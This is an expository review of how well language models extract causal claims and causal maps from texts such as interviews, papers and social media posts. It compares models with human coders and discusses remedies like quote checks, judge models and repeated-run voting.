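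The scores depend partly on which model is the judge. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by about 0.12 on average when they scored the same answers, which is more than the gap between the first and eighth models in the table. The rankings are more trustworthy than the scores, because different judge models ranked the answers similarly, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.91. Nobody checked the judge's grades against those of human graders.

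#### Choosing the factors

Saklad and colleagues also ran the test with the factor names supplied, so the models only had to draw the links and a program could score them exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a link F1 of 0.551. Because this is barely higher than its overall score of 0.535, they conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning rather than identifying the factors.

That comparison is misleading because the 0.535 includes credit for factors, partial matches and links found only in the text, while the 0.551 counts only exact links. The strict link F1 of 0.297 is much more comparable, though a judge model still did the matching. On that comparison, supplying the names nearly doubled the score, and it more than doubled DeepSeek R1's, from 0.226 to 0.502.

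The factor scores support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 found 60% of the published factors under the strict rule. If it had found them at random, it would have had both ends of only 36% of the links, and it recovered 28%. Central factors are probably easier to find than peripheral ones, so the true ceiling was higher, but the model clearly missed many links because it chose different factors. It also had trouble drawing the links, missing almost half of them even when given every factor name.

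Names also caused trouble in preparing the reference diagrams. The researchers wanted to correct small copying errors, but simple programs sometimes merged different factors with similar names, such as GDP and GNP, so they had to use a language model, which they told to leave doubtful cases alone.

#### What the text leaves out

The models did far better when the paper mentioned the factors in its diagram. Saklad and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 label each published factor as explicit in the text, implicit or absent. Overall F1 was about half as high for the papers that mentioned the fewest factors as for those that mentioned the most. The labels cover only whether factors appear, so they don't measure how often a text named both factors in a link without stating the causal claim.

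On average, 12% of the factors in a diagram, or about three, never appeared in the text. If these factors have as many links as the others, roughly 23% of the published links involve at least one of them. A coder who follows the text cannot find those links, and a model that finds them is using background knowledge or guessing well. Some of the factors may be missing because the researchers removed descriptions of the diagram from the text.

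Text length made little difference to the scores. Scores for the longest quarter of the texts were between 0.03 lower and 0.08 higher than for the shortest quarter, depending on the model. One reason may be that longer papers tend to mention more of their factors. Diagrams with loops were no harder than those without, but the scores cover individual links and do not show how many complete loops the models recovered. The reported figures imply that only 2% to 4% of the links that matched the published diagram pointed the wrong way.

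Saklad and colleagues illustrate the failures with a paper on rural livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains. The paper's diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to total grain output. The text calls land and climate "the fundamental conditions for agricultural production" and says that these three measures represent the county's natural capital. DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned rainfall, but its diagram left out both rainfall and sunshine. The model connected arable land to growing cash crops, and added an arrow from flexibility in the use of loans to cash crops.

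An economist who read the same text did better, identifying all three natural factors. But the economist drew arrows from them straight to total household income, skipping the grain output and county GDP that appear in the published diagram. Saklad and colleagues accept this as a valid broader version. Under a strict comparison, all three arrows would count as shortcuts and get no credit. The study's only human reading covers this fragment of one diagram and has no score. The study shows that models rarely reproduce a published diagram from the text around it, but not whether people would come any closer.

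## Links that the text does not support

When a model records a link that the human coder did not, either the human missed it or the text does not support it. Unsupported links are hard to spot because they tend to be plausible. They arise in different ways and need different remedies, though researchers often call them all hallucinations. The interview answers in this table are invented.

| Source of the error | What the interviewee said | Link recorded |
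|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | "The clinic gave out mosquito nets. Malaria is a big problem here." | mosquito nets → less malaria |
| Correlation taken as cause | "The families with radios had better harvests." | radios → better harvests |
| Reversed direction | "The harvest failed because we planted late." | failed harvest → late planting |
| Wish taken as fact | "With a well, we would have grown vegetables." | well → vegetables grown |
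| Real quote, misread | "People think the drought made us sell the goats, but it was the wedding." | drought → goats sold |

### Which of these errors people make

Human coders can make all five errors. The link from mosquito nets to malaria is true, but the interviewee didn't claim it. A malaria specialist coding the interview might well add it without noticing. Coders need background knowledge to understand implicit claims, so the codebook has to specify how much they may add from it.

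People also disagree about when a sequence or a correlation amounts to a causal claim, as the trained coders of protest news did. Models often treat both as causal. A survey by Zhao and colleagues discusses another team's study that found this tendency, and mentions the possible explanation that writers often signal causation with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. However, the survey also cites a study in which Qwen models often did not infer a causal relation even when the text gave enough evidence. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites one study in which models inferred causes from the order of events in a text, and another in which their biased causal judgements mirrored those of people.

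People and models differ most clearly in how often they reverse the direction of causal links. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, had models write short stories about chains of events, with the causes first in some stories and the effects first in others. When the effects came first, GPT-4o often took the event mentioned earlier to be the cause. Some of the researchers, who had not seen the intended chains, worked out the right order in 98 of 100 sampled stories. The stories were simple and explicit, so people would probably make more mistakes with ordinary interviews.

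Whether a link drawn from a wish is an error depends on the purpose of the coding. The interviewee who wanted a well believes that wells help people grow vegetables, so a researcher mapping beliefs might want the link. In an evaluation of what actually changed, the link is an error, so Causal Map told GPT-4 to ignore wishes and hypotheticals. A person who skims the transcript could make the same mistake, or cut a quote short and lose the words that contradict the link. The comparisons of models with human coders don't count each kind of error separately for both, so they don't show which kinds models make more often than human coders on the same text.

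### Recording claims that are false

A coder should record a causal claim whether or not it is true. *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?* (García Corral, Béchara and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called Linguistic Causality Disambiguation. One example is "I couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla took over the runway." Gemma-7B, a small Google model, answered that the sentence was not causal because Godzilla does not exist.

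Nine models had to decide whether each sentence they were given made a causal claim. Fifty sentences came from news that expert organisations had flagged as fake, and another 50 were about events from October to December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The comparison set was 527 sentences from United Nations debates. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for causal and non-causal sentences.

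| Model | UN debates | False claims | New events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.59* | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72* | 0.57* | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.42* | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.53* | 0.53 | 0.54 |

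The five scores with an asterisk are the published scores multiplied by 1.5. The published accuracy and recall in these cases are consistent with each other only if the scoring program treated missing answers as a third class with an F1 of zero. Even one missing answer then lowers the average F1 by a third. García Corral and colleagues report that Llama 405B's F1 fell by 40 points on false claims, the largest drop of any model, but about half of that drop seems to come from the scoring.

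The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both sets of sentences come from online news, which is written more simply than UN speeches. Five of the nine models did worse on the false claims, by 9 to 22 points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. Each set has only 50 sentences, so a single score has a margin of error of more than ten points, and the differences for individual models are uncertain.

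Some models gave no answer for conspiracy theories or for claims without scientific support, and three of them did not process sentences that mentioned genocide. In other cases they extracted the claim correctly and added a harmless warning that it was false. Average scores for marking the cause and effect were within a point of those for the UN debates.

When a model relies on what it learned in training instead of the text, it can add unsupported causal claims or omit ones that the text makes. If it omits claims that contradict its training, a researcher mapping misinformation would lose the claims they were looking for.

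### Stories that contradict common knowledge

Yamin and colleagues tested the same conflict with stories built from real sentences on the web. They asked GPT-4o whether one event in a story caused another. It was right 91% of the time when the correct answer agreed with the model's prior knowledge, but only 52% of the time when the two conflicted. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the conflicting cases to 58%.

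When GPT-4o instead had to arrange all of a story's events in one causal chain, and the researchers took the answers from that chain, accuracy on the conflicting cases was 93%. This method also largely solved the problem with stories that mention effects before their causes. But the improvement disappeared when GPT-4o received both its own chain and one of these stories.

This is a good reason to ask a model for a whole map instead of asking about one pair of factors at a time. However, the chain task was easier than ordinary coding because GPT-4o was given the events and only had to order them, so it couldn't add an unrelated factor. Some of its wrong answers about pairs are also debatable. In one story, a chain of claims runs from streambank erosion to higher prices, and a careful person might hesitate to say that the erosion causes the higher prices.

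### Invented words

Another way to stop a model from relying on prior knowledge is to test it on made-up words. Schoenberg and colleagues (2025) built 24 test descriptions from 56 invented nouns, with sentences such as "The more frimbulators there are, the fewer whatajigs there are." Four of the descriptions contain a single link, 14 a single feedback loop and six several overlapping loops. Because no model can have read about these nouns before, any link that the text does not state must come from misreading the description.

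The 11 models failed 123 of their 264 attempts. Polarity was the only error in 60 of these failures, and invented links were the only error in 17. Most of the others combined several errors. According to Schoenberg and colleagues, students also have trouble with polarity and are often confused that a link gets a plus sign when both factors fall.

The study's appendix, *Log of all test failures*, shows the invented links. Gemini 1.5 Flash was given one sentence about frimbulators reducing whatajigs and added a link from whatajigs back to frimbulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to draw a loop of four factors and also drew all four links in reverse. In a loop of seven, it added six shortcuts, each skipping one factor. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson similarly found too many direct links from policies to outcomes in maps extracted from real documents. Prior knowledge may explain some shortcuts in real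 documents, but it can't explain the shortcuts in these tests.

Newer models pass most or all of the 24 tests. But Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, point out that the descriptions contain no complicated sentences and no correlations that a model might mistake for causes. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can identify plainly stated causes, but not that it would avoid inferring a causal link between the radios and the harvests.

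The seven Gemini and Claude models tested passed at most one of three tests based on real situations, in which they had to draw the causal links that experts consider essential. The scoring ignored extra links, so the failures don't show that the models added unsupported ones. If the background text left out an essential mechanism, a model that correctly recorded only what it read would fail the test.

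### Disaster posts and what the model already knew

Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, included a control that other studies should copy. They gave models a list of permitted factors and about 10,000 social media posts on each of two hurricanes, Irma and Harvey, and asked for the causal links in the posts. They built the reference separately from the posts by taking a general diagram of how storms do damage and keeping only the links that official reports on each hurricane explicitly supported.

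GPT-5.5 scored an F1 of 0.71 on Irma and 0.66 on Harvey, counting factors and links together. Grok 4.3, which could also search social media itself, scored 0.75 and 0.71. The much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.46 and 0.52.

For the control, they replaced the posts with 677 about Irma and 799 about Harvey that an existing dataset classed as uninformative, and turned off any search functions. A model that recorded only links stated in the posts should have returned almost none. The table shows the approximate average number of links GPT-5.5 drew over ten runs, calculated from the published scores.

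| Posts supplied | Links drawn | Links also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Irma, disaster posts | 8.4 | 5.4 of 12 |
| Irma, uninformative posts | 3.4 | 3.4 of 12 |
| Harvey, disaster posts | 6.2 | 4.1 of 11 |
| Harvey, uninformative posts | 3.0 | 1.4 of 11 |

On Irma, GPT-5.5's precision against the truth was 1.00 in the control, where the posts contained no relevant evidence, and 0.64 when they did contain it. Measured against the posts, its precision in the control was presumably close to zero. Comparing a model's links with the truth therefore can't show which ones the text doesn't support, and unsupported links that happen to be true raise the model's score.

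The control also casts doubt on the main result. As many as 3.4 of the 5.4 correct links for Irma could have come from GPT-5.5's training, though the disaster posts may well have stated the same links. The model was given a list of factors, so general knowledge that storms cause floods would be enough to produce such links without any information about Irma itself.

Grok 4.3 correctly drew no map from the uninformative Harvey posts. Jeong and colleagues say it applies stricter standards of evidence, but it drew nearly four links from the uninformative Irma posts, slightly more than GPT-5.5.

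### Requiring a quote

The simplest remedy is to require a verbatim quote for every link and have a program check that the quote appears in the text. This catches invented text and takes very little effort. It would probably have exposed many of GPT-5.5's links in the hurricane control, because the model would have had trouble finding posts to quote.

Checking that a quote appears in the transcript doesn't catch misreading. The words "the drought made us sell the goats" can match an interview exactly even if the surrounding sentences give a different reason for the sale, such as a wedding. In the 2023 interviews about American problems, Causal Map's researchers rejected links whose quotes didn't match the transcript, but only 65% of the links they then checked received full marks. Quotes are still useful, because a person can judge a link much faster with the passage in view. That person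 should also see the sentences around the quote, since they can change its meaning.

In *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, Zhang and Oussalah attach a supporting snippet to each relation they extract from humanitarian reports. They also restrict each request to one type of aid, which they say reduces the number of excess relations. But a coder who looks only for the effects of cash grants, for example, won't find out what else people thought had helped them.

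### A second model as judge

Checking every quote by hand takes time, so researchers often ask another model whether the text supports each link. This works only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same company or family.

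Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. They estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with this formula:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is about 3.5.

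Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If each judge errs on 8% of items, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of items, while two of these judges would both be wrong on about 5%. When one of them is wrong, a second is therefore also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

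Choosing judges from different companies made little difference in this test. Adding weaker open models brought in more independent errors, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

These judges compared answers rather than checking causal links, so the exact figures may not carry over. A judge that checks links one at a time is also answering the kind of question on which GPT-4o did badly when a story contradicted what it had learned in training. It may approve the link about mosquito nets and reject a surprising claim that the interviewee did make. Instructing the judge more carefully may not fix this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models told to pay attention to negation and scope still repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge.

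### Repeated runs

Another remedy is to run the same prompt several times and keep only the links that recur. Suppose a researcher runs a model nine times and keeps every link that appears in at least four runs. If the model finds a link with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the probability of keeping it is:

P(keep) = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), summed over k = 4 to 9

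If a link is kept only when at least four of nine independent runs record it, a true link that the model finds 70% of the time is kept with probability 0.97, and a false link that it records 20% of the time is kept with probability 0.09.

Suppose a report contains 50 true links, and there are 50 false ones that a model might extract from it. A single run would return on average 35 true and 10 false links, for a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.70. The vote, which requires eight more runs, would return about 49 true and four false links, raising precision to 0.92 and recall to 0.97.

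But the calculation assumes that errors vary from run to run. Suppose the model finds the same 35 true links, misses the same 15, and records the same 10 false links in every run. Each run has the same precision and recall as before, but the vote changes nothing. All 10 false links appear in all nine runs, which makes them look especially reliable.

Real models fall somewhere in between, so researchers have to measure the benefit on the kind of text in question, as some have done with economics papers. GPT-4o's errors in the invented-word tests look like the repeated kind, because it made the same polarity mistake in all 14 descriptions it failed. But it passed all four single-sentence tests, including one with the same kind of wording, so checking each sentence separately would probably have fixed more of these errors than running the whole description nine times.

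Causal Map ran GPT-4 with its temperature, which controls randomness in the output, set to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Repeated runs would then be nearly identical, so a vote among them would change little. Using different models or differently worded prompts gives more variety, but the results can still share errors, as the judges can. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out more generally that when models consistently make the same error, checks based on agreement have no contradiction to detect.

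### When the human missed the link

Some of the model's links look unsupported only because the human coder left them out, perhaps from fatigue or because they seemed too obvious to write down. Counting every link missing from the reference coding as an error therefore makes the model look less accurate than it is. Having a reviewer check only the model's links, knowing they are the model's, would correct the bias in only one direction, because nobody would check the human's links for the same faults.

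Blind re-rating judges the human's and the model's links by the same standard. The researcher pools the links, puts them in the same format, removes any sign of where they came from and shuffles them. Raters who did none of the original coding then read the full passage and decide whether it supports each link, marking the words that support it. It helps to mix in some plausible links that neither coder recorded and that the text clearly doesn't support. A rater who accepts many of these is relying on prior knowledge too.

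In the test of QualCausal, the program recorded 67 links and the human reference contained 65, with 54 in common. Only the program recorded 13 of the links, and only the humans recorded 11. Suppose blind raters accepted all 54 shared links, six of the program's 13 and nine of the humans' 11. The text would then support at least 69 links.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program, scored against the human reference | 0.81 | 0.83 |
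| Program, after re-rating | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Humans, after re-rating | 0.97 | 0.91 |

In this example, nearly half of the program's apparent false links were links that the human coders had missed, but the humans still did better on both measures. Different ratings could have reversed that result. Recall is still slightly too high for both the program and the humans, because the pool doesn't include links that everyone missed.

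Re-rating every link would use up much of the time that a model saves, but a random sample of passages is enough to estimate the error rates. Researchers can also use this sample to test a judge model before it checks the remaining links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends testing each combination of model and judge separately, since a judge that catches one model's mistakes may make the same mistakes as another model.

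## When the text itself is a poor source of causal claims

A coder can record every claim in a text correctly and still produce a poor causal map, because the text may leave a link unstated, state it vaguely or state it wrongly. Suppose three reports discuss nurses' working hours. A ward report says that shifts grew to twelve hours in March and that medication errors rose in April. A review says that long shifts "have been linked to" errors. A hospital study says that long shifts cause errors, although its results show no clear difference in errors between long and short shifts. Better extraction can't repair these texts, but a good record can show what is wrong with them.

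### Unstated links

The ward report doesn't claim that longer shifts cause errors, so a careful coder adds that arrow only if the codebook allows implicit claims, and marks it as an inference. An interviewer could ask a follow-up question, but someone coding a finished document usually can't. Academic papers have the same gaps. Some factors in the diagrams that Saklad and colleagues collected never appeared in the accompanying text.

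People and models differ in how much they read into a text. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini list what 30 short texts stated or implied, including what must have happened before and what would happen next. The models then reviewed their inferences and rejected those they classed as unsupported. For texts about social situations, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements that both it and people judged, while people rejected 7.0%. For shorter, more factual texts, the figures were 14.8% and 10.9%, a gap that may be due to chance.

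That seems to conflict with the evidence that models often mistake a sequence of events for cause and effect. But these models were told to challenge their own inferences, which probably made them stricter, and many of the inferences were about feelings or intentions rather than causes. People also added many statements that the models had missed, but this comparison is unfair to the models because it pools many people's suggestions. On average, about 34 people reviewed each model's list for a social text, and about a dozen for a factual one.

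Some researchers want models to infer links that the text doesn't state. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) treat a stated cause and effect as the two ends of a chain and have models propose the events in between. They check the proposals against 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs, which tests whether a link is true, not whether the writer had it in mind. Such links may be useful to a modeller, but they should be labelled on the map as coming from the language model.

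### Vague wording

Researchers who study scientific writing place claims on a scale of strength:

| Strength | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Long shifts are associated with medication errors. |
| Hedged cause | Long shifts may increase medication errors. |
| Plain cause | Long shifts increase medication errors. |

The scale describes the wording, not the quality of the evidence. Someone can make a plain causal claim with no data, or describe the result of a large randomised trial as an association.

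Journal rules encourage some of the vagueness. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of medical articles, the journal JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials. Of the 66 articles reviewed, 59 used the term "risk factor", and in some it implicitly meant a cause or a target for intervention.

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, measured how trained readers interpret such wording. Their 48 reviewers assessed 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. For each abstract, two reviewers independently identified the main sentence linking an exposure to an outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation: not at all, weakly, moderately or strongly. A third reviewer read both reviews and decided the final rating.

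The two independent reviewers gave the same rating only 35% of the time, compared with about 28% if they had assigned ratings at random in the proportions of the final results. They were two or three levels apart in 24% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, lower than the alpha for coders deciding whether sentences about protests were causal at all. The reviewers had an hour of training, written guidance and a discussion channel, so Haber and colleagues reasonably attribute the disagreement to the language rather than to carelessness.

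The most common linking word was "associate", which appeared in 46% of the 1,170 abstracts. "Cause" was the main linking word in nine. When the reviewers rated words on their own, 26 of 47 thought "associate" implied at least some causation. In actual sentences, they gave it some causal strength 79% of the time. A codebook that treats "associated with" as non-causal is easy to apply, but it will often contradict how readers interpret the sentence.

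The rest of the abstract may not help, because its recommendations can imply causation more strongly than the linking sentence does. This happened in 44.5% of the 400 abstracts that recommended some action. An author might write that long shifts are associated with errors and then advise hospitals to shorten shifts, which makes little sense unless long shifts cause errors. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites a similar problem in human medicine, where 20% of 60 studies used causal language inconsistently. A careful coder keeps the original linking words, rates their strength in a separate field, and notes any recommendation that implies a stronger causal claim.

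### Models and the strength of a claim

*Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?* (Kim, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 200 sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts, with 50 at each of the three levels above and 50 labelled "no relationship". ChatGPT's F1, averaged over the four labels, was 0.49. BioBERT, a small model pretrained on medical text and fine-tuned for this task, had scored 0.88 in an earlier test on the larger collection that the 200 sentences came from.

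ChatGPT classified only six of the 50 hedged claims correctly and misclassified 38 as correlations. It also misclassified 29 of the 50 plain causal claims as correlations, so hedging doesn't explain all of its errors.

The name of one label caused part of the trouble. The dataset calls hedged claims "conditional causal", and when Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT what that meant, it described a cause that works only under certain conditions. They replaced "conditional" with "possible", and ChatGPT then labelled 37 of the 50 hedged claims correctly. Its average F1 rose to 0.63, still well below BioBERT's. However, it now labelled 19 of the 50 plain causal claims as possible. BioBERT had learned the category from labelled examples, while this prompt did not define it for ChatGPT. Anyone writing a codebook for a model should define each label and check how the model interprets it.

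Other systems and people also struggle with hedged claims. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes models trained to detect exaggeration by comparing scientific abstracts with press releases. The models struggled most when one text made a plain causal claim and the other a hedged one. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a fine-tuned BioBERT to label 81,132 conclusions, citing two comparisons in which it had advantages over ChatGPT models. The study then merged hedged causal claims with correlational ones because general readers often confuse them. In a causal map, that would remove the difference between an author who suspects a cause and one who reports only a correlation.

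Some newer evidence concerns the easier distinction between correlation and cause. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 mini extract causal findings from economics and finance papers and instructed it to exclude simple correlations. They ran it three times on each paper and kept findings that appeared at least twice. Three economics professors then checked 206 of these. In 95% of cases, the professors gave at least two points out of three for whether the paper presented a causal effect backed by a suitable research method.

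This is a good result, but two of the professors co-wrote the paper. The check also didn't count findings that GPT-5 mini missed, and it didn't test hedges separately. A search in December 2026 found no scores for 2026 models on Kim and colleagues' four labels, so it is unclear whether the old weakness persists.

### Claims stronger than their evidence

In the hospital study, the authors claim that long shifts cause errors, but their results show no clear difference. A careful coder records both and doesn't correct the claim to fit the results. A coder who reads only the abstract may miss the conflict.

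Medical researchers call favourable reporting of weak results "spin". Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 abstracts with spin. The abstracts all described cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcomes. Researchers had also rewritten each abstract without spin. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10.

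Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 for human experts in an earlier study that used the same abstracts. Every model was more affected than the experts, including those that detected spin well when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly classified 97% of the abstracts. When the prompt told the models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the average effect fell to 1.1 points.

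These ratings measure a model's conclusions from an abstract, not its ability to record the authors' claims. The result matters most when a reviewer asks a model "Does this treatment work?" instead of "What do the authors claim, and what did they measure?" Only the answer to the second question lets the reviewer spot a mismatch between the claims and the measurements.

Summarising papers before coding them can create the same problem. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared human summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for the human ones. A coder working from such summaries could faithfully record claims that are broader than those in the original articles.

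Models may also help find overstated claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a framework that compares the claims in a paper with the evidence elsewhere in it and scores how far the wording goes beyond that evidence. But the framework can only reveal a mismatch within the paper. If the hospital had counted its errors badly, the claim and the reported results could agree and both be wrong.

### Null and contrary findings

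Suppose 20 studies test whether long shifts affect errors, and six find that they do. Another six test whether understaffing increases errors, and all six find that it does. A map that stores only claimed effects shows six supporting studies for each link, although the evidence for them is very different.

The map can even show effects that don't exist. If 40 teams test a treatment that does nothing, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, on average one will report an increase and one a decrease by chance. The map would then show two contradictory arrows and omit the other 38 studies.

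Codebooks often cause this loss. Under the annotator instructions in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, "Exercise causes not death" does not count as causal. In the ChatGPT test, which used four labels, "No relationship" seems to cover both a finding of no effect and a sentence that mentions no relationship. An older seven-level scale kept these apart. A coder should record a null finding as a separate result, preferably with the size of the study, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

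Lee and colleagues do keep these results. They label each of their 10,490 findings as an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or mixed. They also record the setting and research method, and keep verbatim supporting passages for checking.

They also built a benchmark from these records, but it tests judgement in context, not extraction. The model gets a description of the setting, a cause and an effect, but not the paper, and has to predict what the study found. In a harder version, it also sees the result of a related study from a different setting. In the last version, that result is false. The table shows the average accuracy of 19 models, according to the October 2026 revision.

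| Actual finding | Economics | Finance | With a related result | With a false related result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 80% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Decrease | 66% | 65% | 73% | 53% |
| No significant effect | 18% | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| Mixed | 14% | 25% | 49% | 53% |
| All findings | 69% | 67% | 75% | 59% |

The models predicted null effects correctly 19% of the time on average over the four columns. In the paper's first version, which used different models and questions, the figure was 9.5%. Random guessing among the four labels would get 25% of null effects right, so the models are biased toward predicting an effect. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and allowed GPT-4o to answer "unknown", it did so less than 10% of the time.

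The drop from 75% to 59% suggests that the models rely on the related study. The related study had the same result as the target study in 291 of 415 pairs, so a model that copied it would score 70% when the related result was true and 10% when it was false. Newer models are less affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 91% to 88%, while GPT-4o fell from 65% to 40%. False related results can mislead people too. Three economists who each answered ten questions with false related results got 23% right, compared with an average of 50% for the commercial models on the same questions.

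None of this shows that models misread null findings when they have the paper. The professors who checked GPT-5 mini's extractions gave at least two points out of three for the direction of the effect in 98% of cases. But that figure combines all four labels, and null findings may be harder than the rest. Haber and colleagues report that many of their human reviewers struggled to judge the causal wording of sentences about null results. A test of extraction should therefore score null findings separately. If a paper doesn't report a result, the record should be marked "not reported", because a model asked to fill the gap will probably supply an effect.

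### Ten papers repeating one source

Now suppose ten papers discuss long shifts and errors:

| Papers | Wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long shifts were associated with errors | Survey of 200 nurses at one hospital |
| 2 to 4 | Long shifts may increase errors | Citation of paper 1 |
| 5 to 10 | Long shifts increase errors | Citation of paper 2, 3 or 4 |

A coder who records each paper correctly gets ten sources for the link, six of which state it as fact, but the only evidence is one survey that found a correlation. The formula for the effective number of judges also counts ten reports with perfectly correlated errors as one.

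To prevent this, the coder needs to record each claim's provenance: whether the authors found the effect themselves or took it from someone else, which source they cite, and what type of evidence supports it, such as a trial, a survey or an opinion. An analyst could then count the ten papers as one survey, and would know which nine to re-examine if the survey were withdrawn.

Some of this information is easy to collect. *RIGOURATE* uses a panel of language models to pick out the claims that are a paper's own. A codebook rule that excludes reported claims is less reliable, because a writer can state someone else's claim as fact and add a citation. Tracing the citations takes more work. Papers 5 to 10 don't cite the survey directly, so coding one paper at a time won't reveal that they depend on it.

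The repetitions are still worth keeping for research on what people in the field believe. Each of the ten papers states the belief, and the change in wording from "associated with" to "increase" is part of the belief's history.

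## Reviewing a research literature, including AI safety research

A reviewer can trace ten papers back to one survey in an afternoon, but a field may have tens of thousands of papers. *Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2026), the largest documented project of this kind, used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to extract claims from 44,852 economics working papers from 1980 to 2023. Garg and Fetzer wanted to measure how often economists support their claims with methods that can separate cause from correlation.

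### Nine lists of links per paper

The extraction had three stages. First, GPT-4o-mini read the first 30 pages of a paper and wrote a structured summary that included verbatim quotes of the paper's claims. Next, the model turned the summary into a list of links and noted which research method supported each one. Finally, a program replaced each cause and effect with the closest JEL code, which economists use to classify papers by subject. Garg and Fetzer ran the first stage three times and the second stage three times on each summary, which gave nine lists per paper. They kept a link if it appeared in at least four lists.

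The codes make papers comparable, but they are coarse. In an illustration based on a well-known paper about social mobility, "parent income" and "income inequality" both receive the code D31, for the distribution of income and wealth. In another illustration, the program assigned imported components to Y20, the code for introductory material. A chain of links through these codes may therefore switch from one factor to quite a different one.

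Garg and Fetzer also use the word "causal" in an unusual way. They count a link as causal only if the paper supports it with one of five research designs:

| Design | How it separates cause from correlation |
|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Assigns the treatment by chance |
| Difference-in-differences | Compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups |
| Instrumental variables | Uses an outside influence that affects the outcome only through the cause |
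| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cutoff |
| Synthetic control | Compares the affected case with a weighted mix of unaffected ones |

This rule classifies links by the evidence a paper offers, regardless of how strongly the claim is worded. If a theorist argues that shocks to large firms cause swings in the whole economy, the rule labels the link non-causal, even though the claim is causal. A correlation also gets an arrow in the map, with the same label.

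By this measure, the average share of causal links in a paper rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. The share trends upward regardless of how many of the nine lists a link must appear in. Over the whole period, it averages 22% if a link must appear in four lists and 27% if it must appear in all nine, probably because the model finds links with a named research design more consistently. Requiring all nine also cuts the number of papers with any links from 42,404 to 8,792.

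The model also recorded the direction, size and statistical significance of effects, but Garg and Fetzer left these out of the main analysis because papers report them so differently. Their maps therefore don't distinguish effects from null findings.

### Checking the model against itself

To check the links, Garg and Fetzer gave GPT-4o-mini only the verbatim quotes from the first stage and had it extract the links again. They used this second list as the reference and compared it with links that had recurred once, twice or three times.

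| Link appeared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| At least twice | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Three times | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Links that recur across runs are more likely to match the quotes, but keeping only those links also removes many that the quotes support, as one would expect from a stricter filter. This result is less favourable than the theory of repeated runs predicts for independent errors, where a vote can raise both precision and recall.

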